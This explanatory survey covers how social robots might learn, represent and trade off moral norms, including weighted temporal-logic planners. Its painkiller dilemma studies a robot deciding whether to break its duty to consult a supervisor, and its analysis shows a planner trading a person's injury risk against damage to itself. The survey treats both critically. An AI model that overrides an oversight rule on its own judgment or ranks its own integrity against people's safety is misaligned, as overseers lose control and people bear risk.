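# Moral competence and norm learning in social robots

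## What moral competence in a social robot consists of

Moral competence is the set of capacities that people expect of one another in moral life. A morally competent person knows the norms of the community, has words for right and wrong, judges what others do, decides how to act and can discuss all of this with others. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots live and work together, ask how much of this competence a robot needs. They ask mostly about social robots, which work with, look after or help people, for example as assistants on a hospital ward or carers for people who can no longer leave home.

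In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2014), the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz imagines a home-care robot that feeds a largely immobile patient, makes sure the patient takes the right medicine, and alerts a remote supervisor if the patient's health gets worse. The robot has a goal of keeping the patient's pain low and an obligation to consult the supervisor before giving any drug. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices the patient's expression and offers help in finding a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for a painkiller instead. The robot knows that the drug is appropriate and has no medical side effects. It tries several times to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. It must either break its obligation to consult or let the patient suffer needlessly.

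The psychologist Bertram Malle tells a harsher version in a 2014 interview with Kevin Stacey of Brown University and in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). In it, a cancer patient begs for more morphine while the supervising doctor is out of reach. Scheutz stipulates that the drug in his version is harmless, which makes the obligation to consult look like a formality. Too much morphine can kill, so Malle's robot also has to consider why the rule exists.

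Having the robot check a list of forbidden actions before it acts fails here, because doing nothing belongs on the list as well. Scheutz thinks a human carer's choice would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy the carer had, whether the carer was willing to ignore strict orders, and whether the carer could justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards.

To handle that morning well, the robot needs several different capacities. It has to know the norms of the place, the rules that people there follow and demand of each other, such as consulting before giving medication, relieving pain, and responding when a patient asks for help. It needs words for these norms so that it can understand "you're not allowed to" and tell someone when it has broken a rule. It has to judge how serious each violation would be. It may also have to judge other people, since a supervisor who ignored its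 calls deserves blame, but one whose connection was dead probably does not. It has to decide quickly, then explain its decision to the patient if it refuses or to the supervisor if it agrees.

These capacities are the five parts of a framework developed by Malle and Scheutz. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) had four components: norms and the language for talking about them (as one component), moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015) made moral vocabulary a separate component. *Learning How to Behave* (2019) kept the five parts but divided them into constituents (norms and vocabulary) and activities that draw on them (judgment, decision and communication).

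The regrouping reflects a change in the two researchers' view of moral vocabulary. In 2015 they thought an agent needed it to represent norms and to use them in judging and deciding. By 2019 they held that an agent needs it primarily for communication, though judging, deciding and communicating all still depend on norms. On the later view, a robot with a poor moral vocabulary might act quite well but explain its actions badly.

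The word "affect" also dropped out of the name for judgment, and the 2015 paper shows why it could be left out. People can make moral judgments without much feeling, and Malle and Scheutz knew of no compelling evidence that such judgments require it. They did expect a lack of feeling to cause problems in communication. If a robot says in a flat voice that a man deserves considerable blame for hitting a child, a person nearby may be upset, because people expect a critic to show concern or outrage in proportion to the offense.

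### Competence without moral agency

Much of the earlier debate about machine morality concerned whether a robot could be a moral agent, usually meaning something that can act according to right and wrong, or something that others can hold responsible. Scholars proposed various conditions for being an agent at all, including a body, consciousness, a soul and free will. Malle and Scheutz think these conditions raise more questions than they answer. They also think the usual definitions of a moral agent mix up the capacity to decide and act, mastery of norms, and the qualities that invite or justify other people's moral judgment of the agent. Separating these lets a designer consider each one for a particular robot and job. A security robot may need a different mixture from a care robot.

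Malle and Scheutz leave consciousness off their list of capacities and do not argue about whether a robot could be conscious. They do address free will. Skeptics hold that real choice requires a will that prior causes do not determine, which no programmed machine could have. Malle and Scheutz answer with psychological research on what ordinary people mean by free will, which seems to be no more than the capacity to choose and to carry out an intention without much interference. A robot that gathers knowledge and uses it to guide its actions toward its goals shows that capacity. It must also be able to learn from blame. Blame gives an offender reasons not to repeat the act, and a machine that cannot use those reasons in its next choice gains nothing from them.

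Evidence about the everyday concept of free will is the right evidence for predicting whether people will treat a robot as having made a choice, and people do readily blame robots in experiments. But a survey of that concept can't settle whether the robot deserves the blame, and a philosopher who thinks desert requires an undetermined will has no reason to change their mind because of it.

Malle and Scheutz treat empathy similarly. The ethicist Michael LaChat had argued that a robot able to make moral decisions must be able to feel the pain of others. Malle and Scheutz point out that a person can feel someone's pain and still act badly, so the feeling cannot be what makes the act right. They say the argument tacitly assumes that people who feel others' pain go on to minimize it. Few observers would think an agent was failing to act morally if it minimized pain in another way, such as by paying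 careful attention to how the people around it are doing. The painkiller robot would therefore need to notice its patient's pain and give it weight, but would not need to feel it. It would probably also need to show that it does this, since people judge whether someone cares by behavior such as attending to others and putting them first.

Malle and Scheutz return to moral agency in the 2015 paper, where they treat it as a status that people confer. They suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, if people perceive it to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements. This is a fairly bold prediction about human observers, given how little it requires of the robot.

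Because the elements are separate, an agent can also have some without the others, or have one only to a degree. Young children detect quite a few norm violations but still find it hard to apply the same norms in their own planning. Malle and Scheutz expect robots to be uneven in similar ways, and expect people's trust to vary accordingly. People who see a robot reliably detect violations might trust it as a security monitor, but would want to see much more before letting it make decisions alone. In the painkiller case, a robot that can recognize and describe the conflict, but cannot be relied on to resolve it, could still look for another person to ask. In 2019, Malle and Scheutz judged that current robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence".

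### Starting from what people expect

Malle and Scheutz derive the requirements for a moral robot from psychology rather than from an ethical theory. They list what ordinary people expect of one another, reasoning that people will expect at least some of it from social robots too, and they say the list does not determine what "true" moral competence is. This approach lets a research team start work before philosophers agree on what is right, and test the result. Malle told Stacey that the tests consist of asking people who have dealt with a prototype whether they find its judgments trustworthy and its explanations convincing, and whether they would put their loved ones in its care.

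The obvious objection is that such tests measure acceptance, and a robot can be acceptable without being good. Suppose the staff of a nursing home habitually make troublesome residents wait for pain relief and expect new colleagues to do the same. A robot that learned this norm and explained its delays in the staff's usual phrases would do well on all of Malle's questions, at least if the staff were answering them, while a robot that reported the practice might do badly.

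In the Robohub article, Malle says that a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does, and that a robot with a limited role has far fewer norms to learn. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) acknowledge that some people will try to corrupt a learning machine, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but note that human children face bad teachers too. They write that "we must trust human communities" to make up for such failings and to find ways of correcting a robot that has gone wrong.

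This works for a bad teacher in a decent community, but it does not help much in the nursing home, where the shared norm is itself the problem. The comparison with children also offers limited comfort, because some children grow up to reject what their elders taught them, and nothing in the five elements requires a robot to do that.

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose a training game in which a robot suggests what it would do in a given situation and people from the community correct it. The robot could compare its teachers' corrections, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. The teachers might then notice biases or contradictions in their own norms and raise them with others. The idea is attractive, but they said a full test was yet to come. The game would also catch only biases that show up as inconsistencies,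 so it would miss a prejudice that everybody applies in the same way.

The objection therefore holds against using the framework to certify that a robot's conduct is good. Tests of acceptance can show a designer that a robot lacks something people rely on, such as the ability to give a reason, but people still have to debate whether the reason is a good one.

Another option is to keep robots out of such rooms altogether, though Scheutz regards a ban on autonomous robots as unrealistic. Malle asked Stacey's readers to picture a robot looking after their ailing mother with no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy, and concluded that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". This conclusion holds only for robots that will be doing the job anyway.

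### Norms, preferences and values

Everything in the framework depends on norms. A norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community both follow it and demand of each other that they follow it. Unlike some theorists, Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition, because a community might keep up a norm for generations without ever having to punish anybody.

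They also distinguish between a norm existing in a community, an agent knowing the norm, and an agent complying with it. To comply, the agent must know that people follow the norm and demand that others follow it, and must try to follow it for that reason. A cleaning robot that goes quiet at ten in the evening because of a timer matches the norm without complying in this sense, and it would keep the same schedule if the household changed its habits.

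Context means the circumstances that determine which norms apply. Malle and Scheutz mention the place (an office or a bathroom), the time of day, people's roles (boss or employee), their relationships (stranger or friend) and the activity under way. Even within one business meeting, the discussion and the counting of votes have different norms. If the doctor were at the bedside, the patient's request for a painkiller would not pose a dilemma.

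Norms can be prescriptions (what one should do), prohibitions (what one must not do) or permissions (what one may do). Unlike a prescription, a prohibition rules out an action without specifying what to do instead. In the painkiller case, the obligation to consult requires the robot to call the supervisor and, as long as the call fails, amounts to a prohibition on giving the drug. A robot with only this obligation would wait. But the robot in this case must also relieve pain, so waiting violates a norm too. Norms also differ in strength, from suggestions to requirements.

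Much regular behavior is not governed by norms. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so it is a preference. Waiting in line to order is a norm, because people do it and expect it of each other. The two may look equally regular to an observer, and a robot that could not tell them apart might insist that people take milk or treat waiting in line as optional.

Values are also less specific than norms. A value such as honesty or loyalty is an ideal that many different actions can serve in many contexts, while a norm prescribes a particular way of acting in a particular context. Malle and colleagues think norms probably express the general guidance that values give. For example, "respect the patient" is a value that could support either handing over the painkiller the patient asked for or keeping to the safeguards that protect patients. In the 2015 framework,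 Malle and Scheutz place values at the top of a loose hierarchy, with principles such as being polite to the elderly in the middle and concrete rules such as not eating with one's fingers at the bottom. Each context activates some of the norms and slightly changes their order of importance.

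## How a robot can represent a norm

Before a robot can follow a norm, somebody has to write the norm down in a form that a program can store and compare with other norms. Malle and colleagues proposed one in the 2020 paper that introduced their training game. They define a norm N as a tuple, an ordered list of items, here five of them:

N = ⟨S, C, A, Dᶠ, P⟩

S is the community, C is the context and A is the action. D, the deontic operator, marks the action as prescribed, prohibited or permitted. Its force, f, is how strongly people demand that others perform or omit the action. P, the prevalence, is the extent to which the community follows the norm. Malle and colleagues suggest combining the operator and its force on a single scale, where −1 is the strongest prohibition, 0 is a permission and +1 is the strongest prescription.

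For the norm of being quiet in a library, S might be the students and staff of one university, C the reading room, and A keeping quiet. As an illustration, f could be 0.8, and P could be 0.9 if nine in ten visitors comply. In the library café, f drops to about 0. During a story hour for toddlers and their parents in the reading room, both numbers probably fall, although the room is the same.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues listed six properties of human norms that an artificial agent has to capture. The first four are type, dependence on context, prevalence and strength. The fifth is that norms can conflict, and people then need the norms' strengths to decide which one to break. The sixth is that the norms of one context form some structure, perhaps a network with the strong or widely shared norms at its core and the weaker ones at the edge.

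The tuple includes the first four. One number represents both type and strength, and its sign distinguishes prescriptions from prohibitions. Prevalence is a separate element, whereas a proposal mentioned in the 2019 paper treats it as the uncertainty around the estimate of strength. Separating prevalence from strength makes sense because one can be high while the other is low. While a community's norms are changing, people sometimes keep demanding behavior that few of them still practice. They may also widely follow a norm that nobody strongly demands, because following it benefits them.

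Both papers report prevalence as the share of participants who named or recognized a norm for a scene. In the 2019 paper, that share runs from 94% for the most common norm down to 21% for the eighth. But nearly everyone would name the speed limit as a norm of the road, and many drivers break it, so a robot that used such figures for P would overestimate how many people obey.

Resolving conflicts takes an algorithm outside the tuple, and its results can only be as good as the values of f. The tuple also can't represent how norms relate to each other, since it describes one norm at a time. Malle and colleagues arrange their norms in a cube whose dimensions are contexts, actions, and deontic operators with their force. One slice of the cube holds the norms of one context. An action with no entry in the slice is irrelevant there, which distinguishes it from an action that people explicitly permit.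 The cube drops S and P, presumably because a given robot serves one community. It also can't represent the links of the 2019 network, which would store how likely two norms are to come up together.

### How strong is "frowned upon"?

The force f is useful only if people in a community share a sense of how strong a norm is. Malle looked for evidence of this in the words people use to teach norms in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020). If "frowned upon" and "forbidden" were loose synonyms, people would have no reason to agree on which is stronger.

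In the first of four studies, 120 people recruited online each ranked 23 words of either prohibition or prescription from strongest to weakest. An average participant's ranking correlated 0.76 with the group's for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions. Malle computed the same measure for people's judgments of how good or bad various acts were and got about 0.7.

The second study used ratings from 1 to 10 and split the words into two sets. Average ratings matched the earlier rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), and words that appeared in both sets got nearly the same rating whatever other words surrounded them. The third asked people to imagine joining a new community and learning its norms from such words. Agreement fell somewhat. In the fourth, 190 people ranked and then rated eight words of one type, and Malle kept the five on each side that both methods separated clearly.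 On a scale from 1 to 11, their average strengths were:

| Prohibition | Mean | Prescription | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| frowned upon | 4.25 | suggested | 5.36 |
| objectionable | 5.89 | encouraged | 6.31 |
| unacceptable | 7.31 | called for | 7.31 |
| barred | 9.47 | expected | 8.87 |
| forbidden | 10.58 | required | 10.30 |

In all four studies, participants as a group ranked "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". Individuals agreed less closely. A stricter statistic, which estimates how well one randomly chosen person's answers match another's, was between 0.54 and 0.69 in the last study. Malle also excluded people whose ranking contradicted the group's from most analyses. In the third study, this applied to 15 of the 101 people who judged prescriptions, although in the first study the exclusions made little difference to the results.

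The participants were English speakers who judged the words without applying them to any act. Malle leaves open whether an "unacceptable" injury is always worse than an "objectionable" one. Word choice seems to affect behavior. In *Language matters*, Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) reported two studies with 2,903 people in which compliance depended on which normative expression a message used. Earlier researchers had treated terms such as "should", "appropriate" and "approved" as interchangeable.

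Malle raises but doesn't settle the question of whether the steps between the words are equal. If a designer converts the ratings to values of f by subtracting 1 and dividing by 10, "suggested" becomes 0.44 and "required" becomes 0.93. A robot that added these values would break one requirement to honor three suggestions, which few people would accept. The studies support a ranking of the words by strength, but a ranking isn't enough for a planner that does arithmetic with the values.

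### Rules, intervals and formulas

Most formal work on norms uses logic, and in particular deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its operators are O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permissible (this P has nothing to do with prevalence). Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write a norm as a rule, with the context on the left and the operator on the right:

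in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, yelling)

A robot can represent a norm as a logical rule, such as "if X is in the library, X is forbidden to yell." A program can combine such rules to derive whether a planned action is permissible, and a person can check every step of the derivation. But the rules don't show how serious a violation is. Yelling and taking a phone call are both forbidden, even if a librarian would forgive one and not the other.

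The logic also has a philosophical problem, known as Jørgensen's dilemma. "Keep quiet" is neither true nor false, but ordinary logic deals with statements that are one or the other. One answer, which *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) adopts, is to treat a norm as a constraint on the possible worlds open to an agent, so an obligation to be quiet rules out every world in which the agent is noisy.

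The conditional arrow also causes a problem, because classical logic counts "if C then D" as true whenever C is false. So while the robot is in the corridor, "if the robot is in the library, it is obliged to yell" is true. In 2019 Malle and colleagues suggested an alternative in which the operator relates an action directly to a context.

Exceptions are a more practical difficulty. The nurse robot that Malle and colleagues describe starts with the norm "in a patient's room, be quiet". Later it learns to answer when the patient asks a question, and to announce itself when it brings medication. To avoid a contradiction, it has to treat "patient's room, patient asking a question" as a separate context, so the catalog of contexts grows with every exception. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) instead uses a "defeasible" calculus, in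 which a later obligation can add an exception to an earlier prohibition. In the paper's example, a woman tells an AI agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, and the agent has to reconcile this with her earlier wishes.

Sarathy and colleagues keep the rule and attach evidence to it. They put a belief interval [α, β] in front of each norm, two numbers between 0 and 1 that come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The first number, α, is the support for the norm. The support against it is 1 − β, and the gap between α and β is what the evidence leaves open. A single probability can't show that gap, since 0.5 may mean that people are divided or that the robot has no idea. Their example has five norms for a library:

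| Norm in the library | Interval | For | Against | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| reading is permissible | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Sarathy and colleagues take the center of an interval as the degree to which the norm holds, and its width as a sign of how much evidence there is. So the robot can be confident that the library requires quiet and does not require talking, but it can't tell whether talking is forbidden. They call the interval for "talking is forbidden" wider than the one for "talking is obligatory", but both are 0.3 wide. The intervals differ in position, with the first near the middle and the second near 0.

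An interval does not show how much a norm matters. A robot might have excellent evidence that readers should push in their chairs and patchy evidence that they must not photograph strangers, and the norm about chairs would get the higher interval. Sarathy and colleagues add that their scheme can do without deontic operators, by writing "forbidden(X, talking)" as an ordinary fact with an interval in front. This avoids the disputes about deontic logic, but the designer must then state explicitly that nothing can be both forbidden and obligatory, because ordinary facts don't rule that out.

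*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes this format running on a Pepper, a humanoid robot. The robot stored norms with such intervals for different kinds of scene and created a new norm wherever it had none. The researchers left using these norms to choose actions for future work.

Roboticists often model how a robot chooses actions under uncertainty as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s. Each transition brings a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the planner looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. For a library robot that reshelves books, a state might record where the robot is, which book it carries and how loud its motor is, and the robot would get the reward when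 the book reaches its shelf.

In an MDP of this kind, an action has value only through the states it leads to. Malle and colleagues object that norms give value to the action itself. A robot can deliver a piece of news politely or bluntly and end in the same state, "information delivered", but people care how it was delivered. An MDP also accounts only for the present state, whereas many norms concern the order of actions. For example, a hospital robot should announce itself before it enters a room.

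Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about whole sequences of states. "Always p" is true of a sequence if p holds at every step from now on. "Eventually p" is true if p holds at some step, now or later. "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Since each state of an MDP settles facts such as "in library" and "quiet", every run of the robot makes a given formula true or false. Three examples:

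- always (if in library, then quiet)
- eventually (book on its shelf)
- (not in patient's room) until (announced)

The third formula is slightly too strong. "Until" requires the robot to announce itself eventually, so a robot that never visits the patient would still break the norm if it stayed silent. A designer who cares only about the order has to add "or never in patient's room". Each of the planner's states also has to include whether the robot has announced itself, because an MDP has no other memory.

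Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no natural way to express a permission, because "readers may use the computers" does not rule out any sequence of states. An LTL formula is also either satisfied or violated, so a robot whose wheel squeaks once violates "always quiet" just as much as one that yells all afternoon. Planners that must choose between norms therefore attach weights to the formulas and count the time steps that violate them.

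### From a room to a plan

In all these formats, a norm has no effect until the robot recognizes the context. Researchers do not agree on what a context is. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) found that the term "social context" was used in many different ways, so it proposed a common model. In 2019, Malle and colleagues described two ways to activate norms. A robot can gather features until one context becomes likely, then load all the norms for that context. Or single features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, can each activate their own norms without the robot identifying the overall context. The two methods could also support each other, since a few activated norms may help narrow down where the robot is.

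People seem to activate prescriptions and prohibitions differently. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is supposed, allowed or not allowed to do there. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each scene, 87.5% came up for that scene only, compared with 48.8% of the ten most common prohibitions. People also produced fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less. In the 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues report that people recognized a scene's own prescriptions faster than those borrowed from other scenes, but found no such advantage for prohibitions.

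Their explanation is that a scene brings to mind what to do, while a prohibition comes up only when somebody considers the action. A beach needs no sign against murder, for example, because most visitors never consider it. This fits the 2019 paper's advice that a robot should plan mainly from the prescriptions of its context, since checking every possible action against every prohibition could take far too much computation. If a goal matches none of the prescriptions, the robot can ask whether the goal is really one of its duties. Unlike most visitors to a beach, however, a planner that searches through all the actions available to a robot does not leave such actions out, and may find options that nobody thought to prohibit.

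Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, a dissertation at the Colorado School of Mines, presents a system built with colleagues that connects sensing to planning. A LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, records a cloud of points around the robot, and a place-recognition program matches the cloud to a known place. LiDAR works in poor light and covers all directions, which helps when people block part of the view. The place label goes to the goal manager, a component of DIARC, which is a software architecture that links a robot's perception, language and action. When someone gives the robot a goal, the goal manager sends a planner the goal, the current place and the actions the robot can perform.

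People write the norms into the planner beforehand, in the form "context implies operator(x)". The planner turns each obligation or prohibition into an "always" formula, a constraint that every step of a plan must satisfy. If x is obligatory in a context, no step may include the context without x. If x is forbidden, no step may include both. Jackson gives no constraint for permissions, and none is necessary.

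Jackson and colleagues tested the system in a corridor, a lab, a washroom and a study room in a university building. In each place the robot received a command to report the occupants, which required three actions: making a noise to get people's attention, taking a picture, and reporting. One norm forbade taking pictures in the washroom. Everywhere else the planner returned the three actions in order. In the washroom it returned an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of goals, norms and conditions that cannot all hold together, which showed that taking a picture conflicted with being there. A robot that checked only its next action would have made the noise and then been unable to take the picture. The robot could also use the core to explain a refusal. The test used LiDAR data recorded earlier, and the robot did not carry out the plans.

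The washroom norm also shows how easily a formula can fail to match the norm it is meant to express. In words, the formula is "always, either the robot has not taken a picture, or it is not in the washroom". If "has taken a picture" stays true for the rest of a plan, a robot that photographs the corridor and then drives into the washroom violates the formula, even though it took no pictures there. This did not affect the test, where each plan stayed in one room.

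Ribino and Lodato, of the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, apply norms to an existing plan. Their robot adds actions that social norms make desirable and deletes undesirable ones. This works for a missing greeting but less well for the washroom, where deleting the step of taking a picture would leave the robot with nothing to report.

Jackson's norms belong to particular rooms, so a robot in another building would need a new list. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, make norms portable by storing them in "institutions". An institution is a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. A store, for example, has the role of buyer, the action of paying, cash as an artifact, and the norm "a buyer must pay with cash". A separate mapping, the grounding, assigns the roles to particular people or robots, the actions to things they can physically do, and the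 artifacts to objects in the room. The same store institution can then regulate different markets.

Tomic and colleagues define a norm's meaning by the sequences of states that fulfill it and those that violate it. The norm is neutral for any sequence in neither set, which is useful when a robot is in the middle of a task. For example, if a buyer should get the goods before paying, a buyer who has just walked in has neither obeyed nor disobeyed. Their basic "must" requires an action at least once, like "eventually" in LTL. That works for paying, but being quiet in a library needs their stricter variant, which requires the behavior at all times. An institution makes roles explicit, while the tuple leaves them implicit in the context, but an institution does not include force or prevalence. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) used an earlier version of the framework to control a physical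 system of humans and robots. It left open what happens when institutions overlap, as when children play a game at school and the school's norms still apply.

Neither system represents uncertainty about which context the robot is in. If the place-recognition program mistook the washroom for the study room, Jackson's planner would return a plan with the picture in it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) includes the agent's beliefs in its logic ("doxastic" means concerning belief). Its norms are explicit conditional rules, and the agent's beliefs determine which apply. It also allows norms about norms, which govern when another obligation holds. For example, a designer could write that the duty to consult a supervisor lapses in an emergency.

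But somebody would have to foresee the emergency. When the patient is in pain and the robot's connection is dead, a planner like Jackson's would return only an unsatisfiable core containing the duty to consult, the duty to relieve pain and the missing connection. The 2026 logic allows for cases in which an agent cannot comply with every norm, and selects an action by solving an optimization problem.

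## Planning when every available action breaks a norm

When its connection is down, the painkiller robot can't both consult its supervisor first and relieve its patient's pain now. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a case in which A and B are both obligatory but not possible together.

In standard deontic logic, a single conflict between obligations makes everything obligatory. Logicians call this normative explosion, and it follows from a few harmless-looking rules. If the robot must wait and must also relieve the pain, then it must do both. Doing both is impossible, and in classical logic an impossible statement implies every other statement. Since whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory, the robot would be obligated to do everything, including both washing the windows and leaving them dirty.

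Logicians can block the explosion by weakening one of the principles behind it. Kasenberg and Scheutz object that every such repair gives up a principle that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought" implies "can". A repair also does not determine which of the two duties the robot should break.

Probabilistic planners fail differently. They commonly look for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying all the norms. When the norms conflict, that probability is zero for every policy, so the planner cannot rank waiting by the bed above knocking over the drip.

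### Setting a norm aside for a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot set a norm aside for a while and charge it for doing so. Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) with a positive weight w, which expresses how much the norm matters. The formulas contain no deontic operators, because every formula counts as an obligation. The method then works as follows:

1. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the robot's history one time step at a time and keeps track of whether the history still fits the norm. For "always quiet" it needs only two states, which one could call "intact" and "broken". A noisy step moves it to "broken", and it never gets back.
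2. The planner joins these automata to its Markov decision process (MDP). A state now includes the condition of every automaton as well as the robot's situation, so the planner has a memory of what has happened so far.
3. At every step the robot chooses an ordinary action and, for each norm, either "keep" or "suspend". If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step and stays in its present state, and the robot pays w.
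4. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total payment, among those that satisfy every norm on the steps where the robot keeps it.

The total is the violation cost:

Violation cost = Σₜ γᵗ · (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later penalties count for less. Without it, the total penalty for a norm that the robot must suspend forever would be infinite, and the planner could not compare two policies with infinite penalties.

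This also deals with the squeaking wheel, because a single squeak now adds a penalty of w once, while an afternoon of yelling adds w at every step. After each move, the robot recalculates which past steps it should treat as suspended. If an outcome is unlucky, it adopts the interpretation of its history with the lowest total penalty and chooses its next action from there.

### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with one person. At each step the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in most of the scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. The robot has a battery that it can recharge and a stock of "health" that it can't replenish. They gave it up to four norms, with γ at 0.99:

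| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Even with only the cleaning norm, the robot can't comply, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. A planner that only maximized the probability of compliance would rate all policies equally bad. This planner has the robot vacuum for as long as it can and then dock, because suspending the norm now and then to recharge avoids having to suspend it forever.

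In the second scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97 and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans that.

In the next case, there is broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it damages the robot, but leaving it injures the person whenever they walk in, and the robot cannot warn anyone. Leaving the glass for even one step has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming has a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

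In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and there is a probability of 0.8 that they will still be talking. Warning them and then leaving the glass on the floor for good costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This penalty is lower than the 200 for vacuuming and far lower than the penalty for doing nothing, so the robot interrupts the call. The person stays in the room while talking, so the robot could have waited beside them until they hung up. But interrupting carries a penalty of at most 5, so waiting would be better only if it raised the chance of an injury by less than 1 in 8,000.

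The robot's choices look sensible, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call them reasonable in all four scenarios. But they chose the weights themselves and asked nobody else what the robot should do. The simulations show that the planner finds the policy with the lowest total weight of norm violations, given a list of norms, weights and probabilities. Its choices depend just as much on the list of available actions. A human cleaner would probably warn the person and then fetch a broom, but this robot has no broom, so it never moves the glass.

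The method also needs much more computation as norms are added. Each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations, so four norms multiply the robot's possible actions by 16 and twenty norms by more than a million. The number of states grows exponentially too, because each automaton multiplies it. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that even moderately sized sets of norms soon become intractable, and suggest looking for heuristics that pick out the norms likely to be relevant. A robot that activates only the norms of its current context would have such a heuristic, if it can recognize the context. The planner must also know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

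### What the sums assume

Adding up weights over time steps implies the moral judgment that breaking a minor norm for long enough is worse than briefly breaking a grave one. Without discounting, a floor that stays dirty for 40,001 steps would count as worse than a person being injured for one step.

Discounting limits this, because the total penalty for breaking a norm of weight w can't exceed w / (1 − γ), or 100w when γ is 0.99. The penalty for a dirty floor therefore can't exceed 100, which is less than the penalty for one immediate step of damage to the robot. The penalty for talking over people is limited to 500, and after 51 steps it exceeds the penalty for that damage. An immediate and certain injury outweighs violations of all the other norms together, since their combined penalty can't exceed 20,600.

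Few injuries are immediate and certain, however. The planner multiplies the penalty for an injury by its probability, so a 1-in-200 chance of one step of injury counts the same as one step of damage to the robot. Other things being equal, the robot would expose a person to a 1-in-250 risk of injury to avoid being damaged itself. It would also accept a certain injury about 530 steps in the future, because discounting reduces the penalty from 40,000 to less than 200 by then.

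The discount factor affects ordinary choices too. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, warning the person and leaving the glass would cost about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though nobody's view of the importance of clean floors or intact robots had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether a future wrong should count for less. Of the alternatives they consider, a planner with a fixed time limit is short-sighted in much the same way, and one that minimizes the average cost per step over an infinite future ignores temporary violations altogether.

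Counting time steps works well for some norms. The painkiller robot's planner, for example, should treat an hour of pain as worse than a minute of it. Counting time steps works badly for lies and broken promises, because a lie takes a few seconds to tell but may affect a person for years. A designer could give such acts very large weights, but the weights would then combine how wrong an act is with a correction for how briefly it lasts.

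### Strict priority

An alternative is to rank the norms and never let a lower one outweigh a higher one. Scheutz's own group moved toward this approach in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020), which gives each norm a priority as well as a weight. The robot can trade norms of the same priority against each other by weight, but it will break any number of lower-priority norms to keep a higher one. In the paper's example, a robot shopping for its owner has a rule to bring back an object and a higher-priority rule against shoplifting. If it can't afford the object, it leaves without it.

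A designer could get the same effect with weights alone by making the weight for shoplifting larger than the sum of all the weights below it. But the designer may not know how many objects the store sells, and so may not know how large that sum is. Priorities also make clear which norms people would trade off and which they would not. They can be set from less detailed evidence too, since a strict order needs only a ranking like the one Malle found for norm words.

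The 2020 planner also stops counting time steps. It treats a norm as either satisfied or violated over the whole run, so a minor violation no longer grows more serious by lasting longer. However, this brings back the problem of the squeaking wheel, because once the robot has broken "always quiet", even yelling does not count as a further violation.

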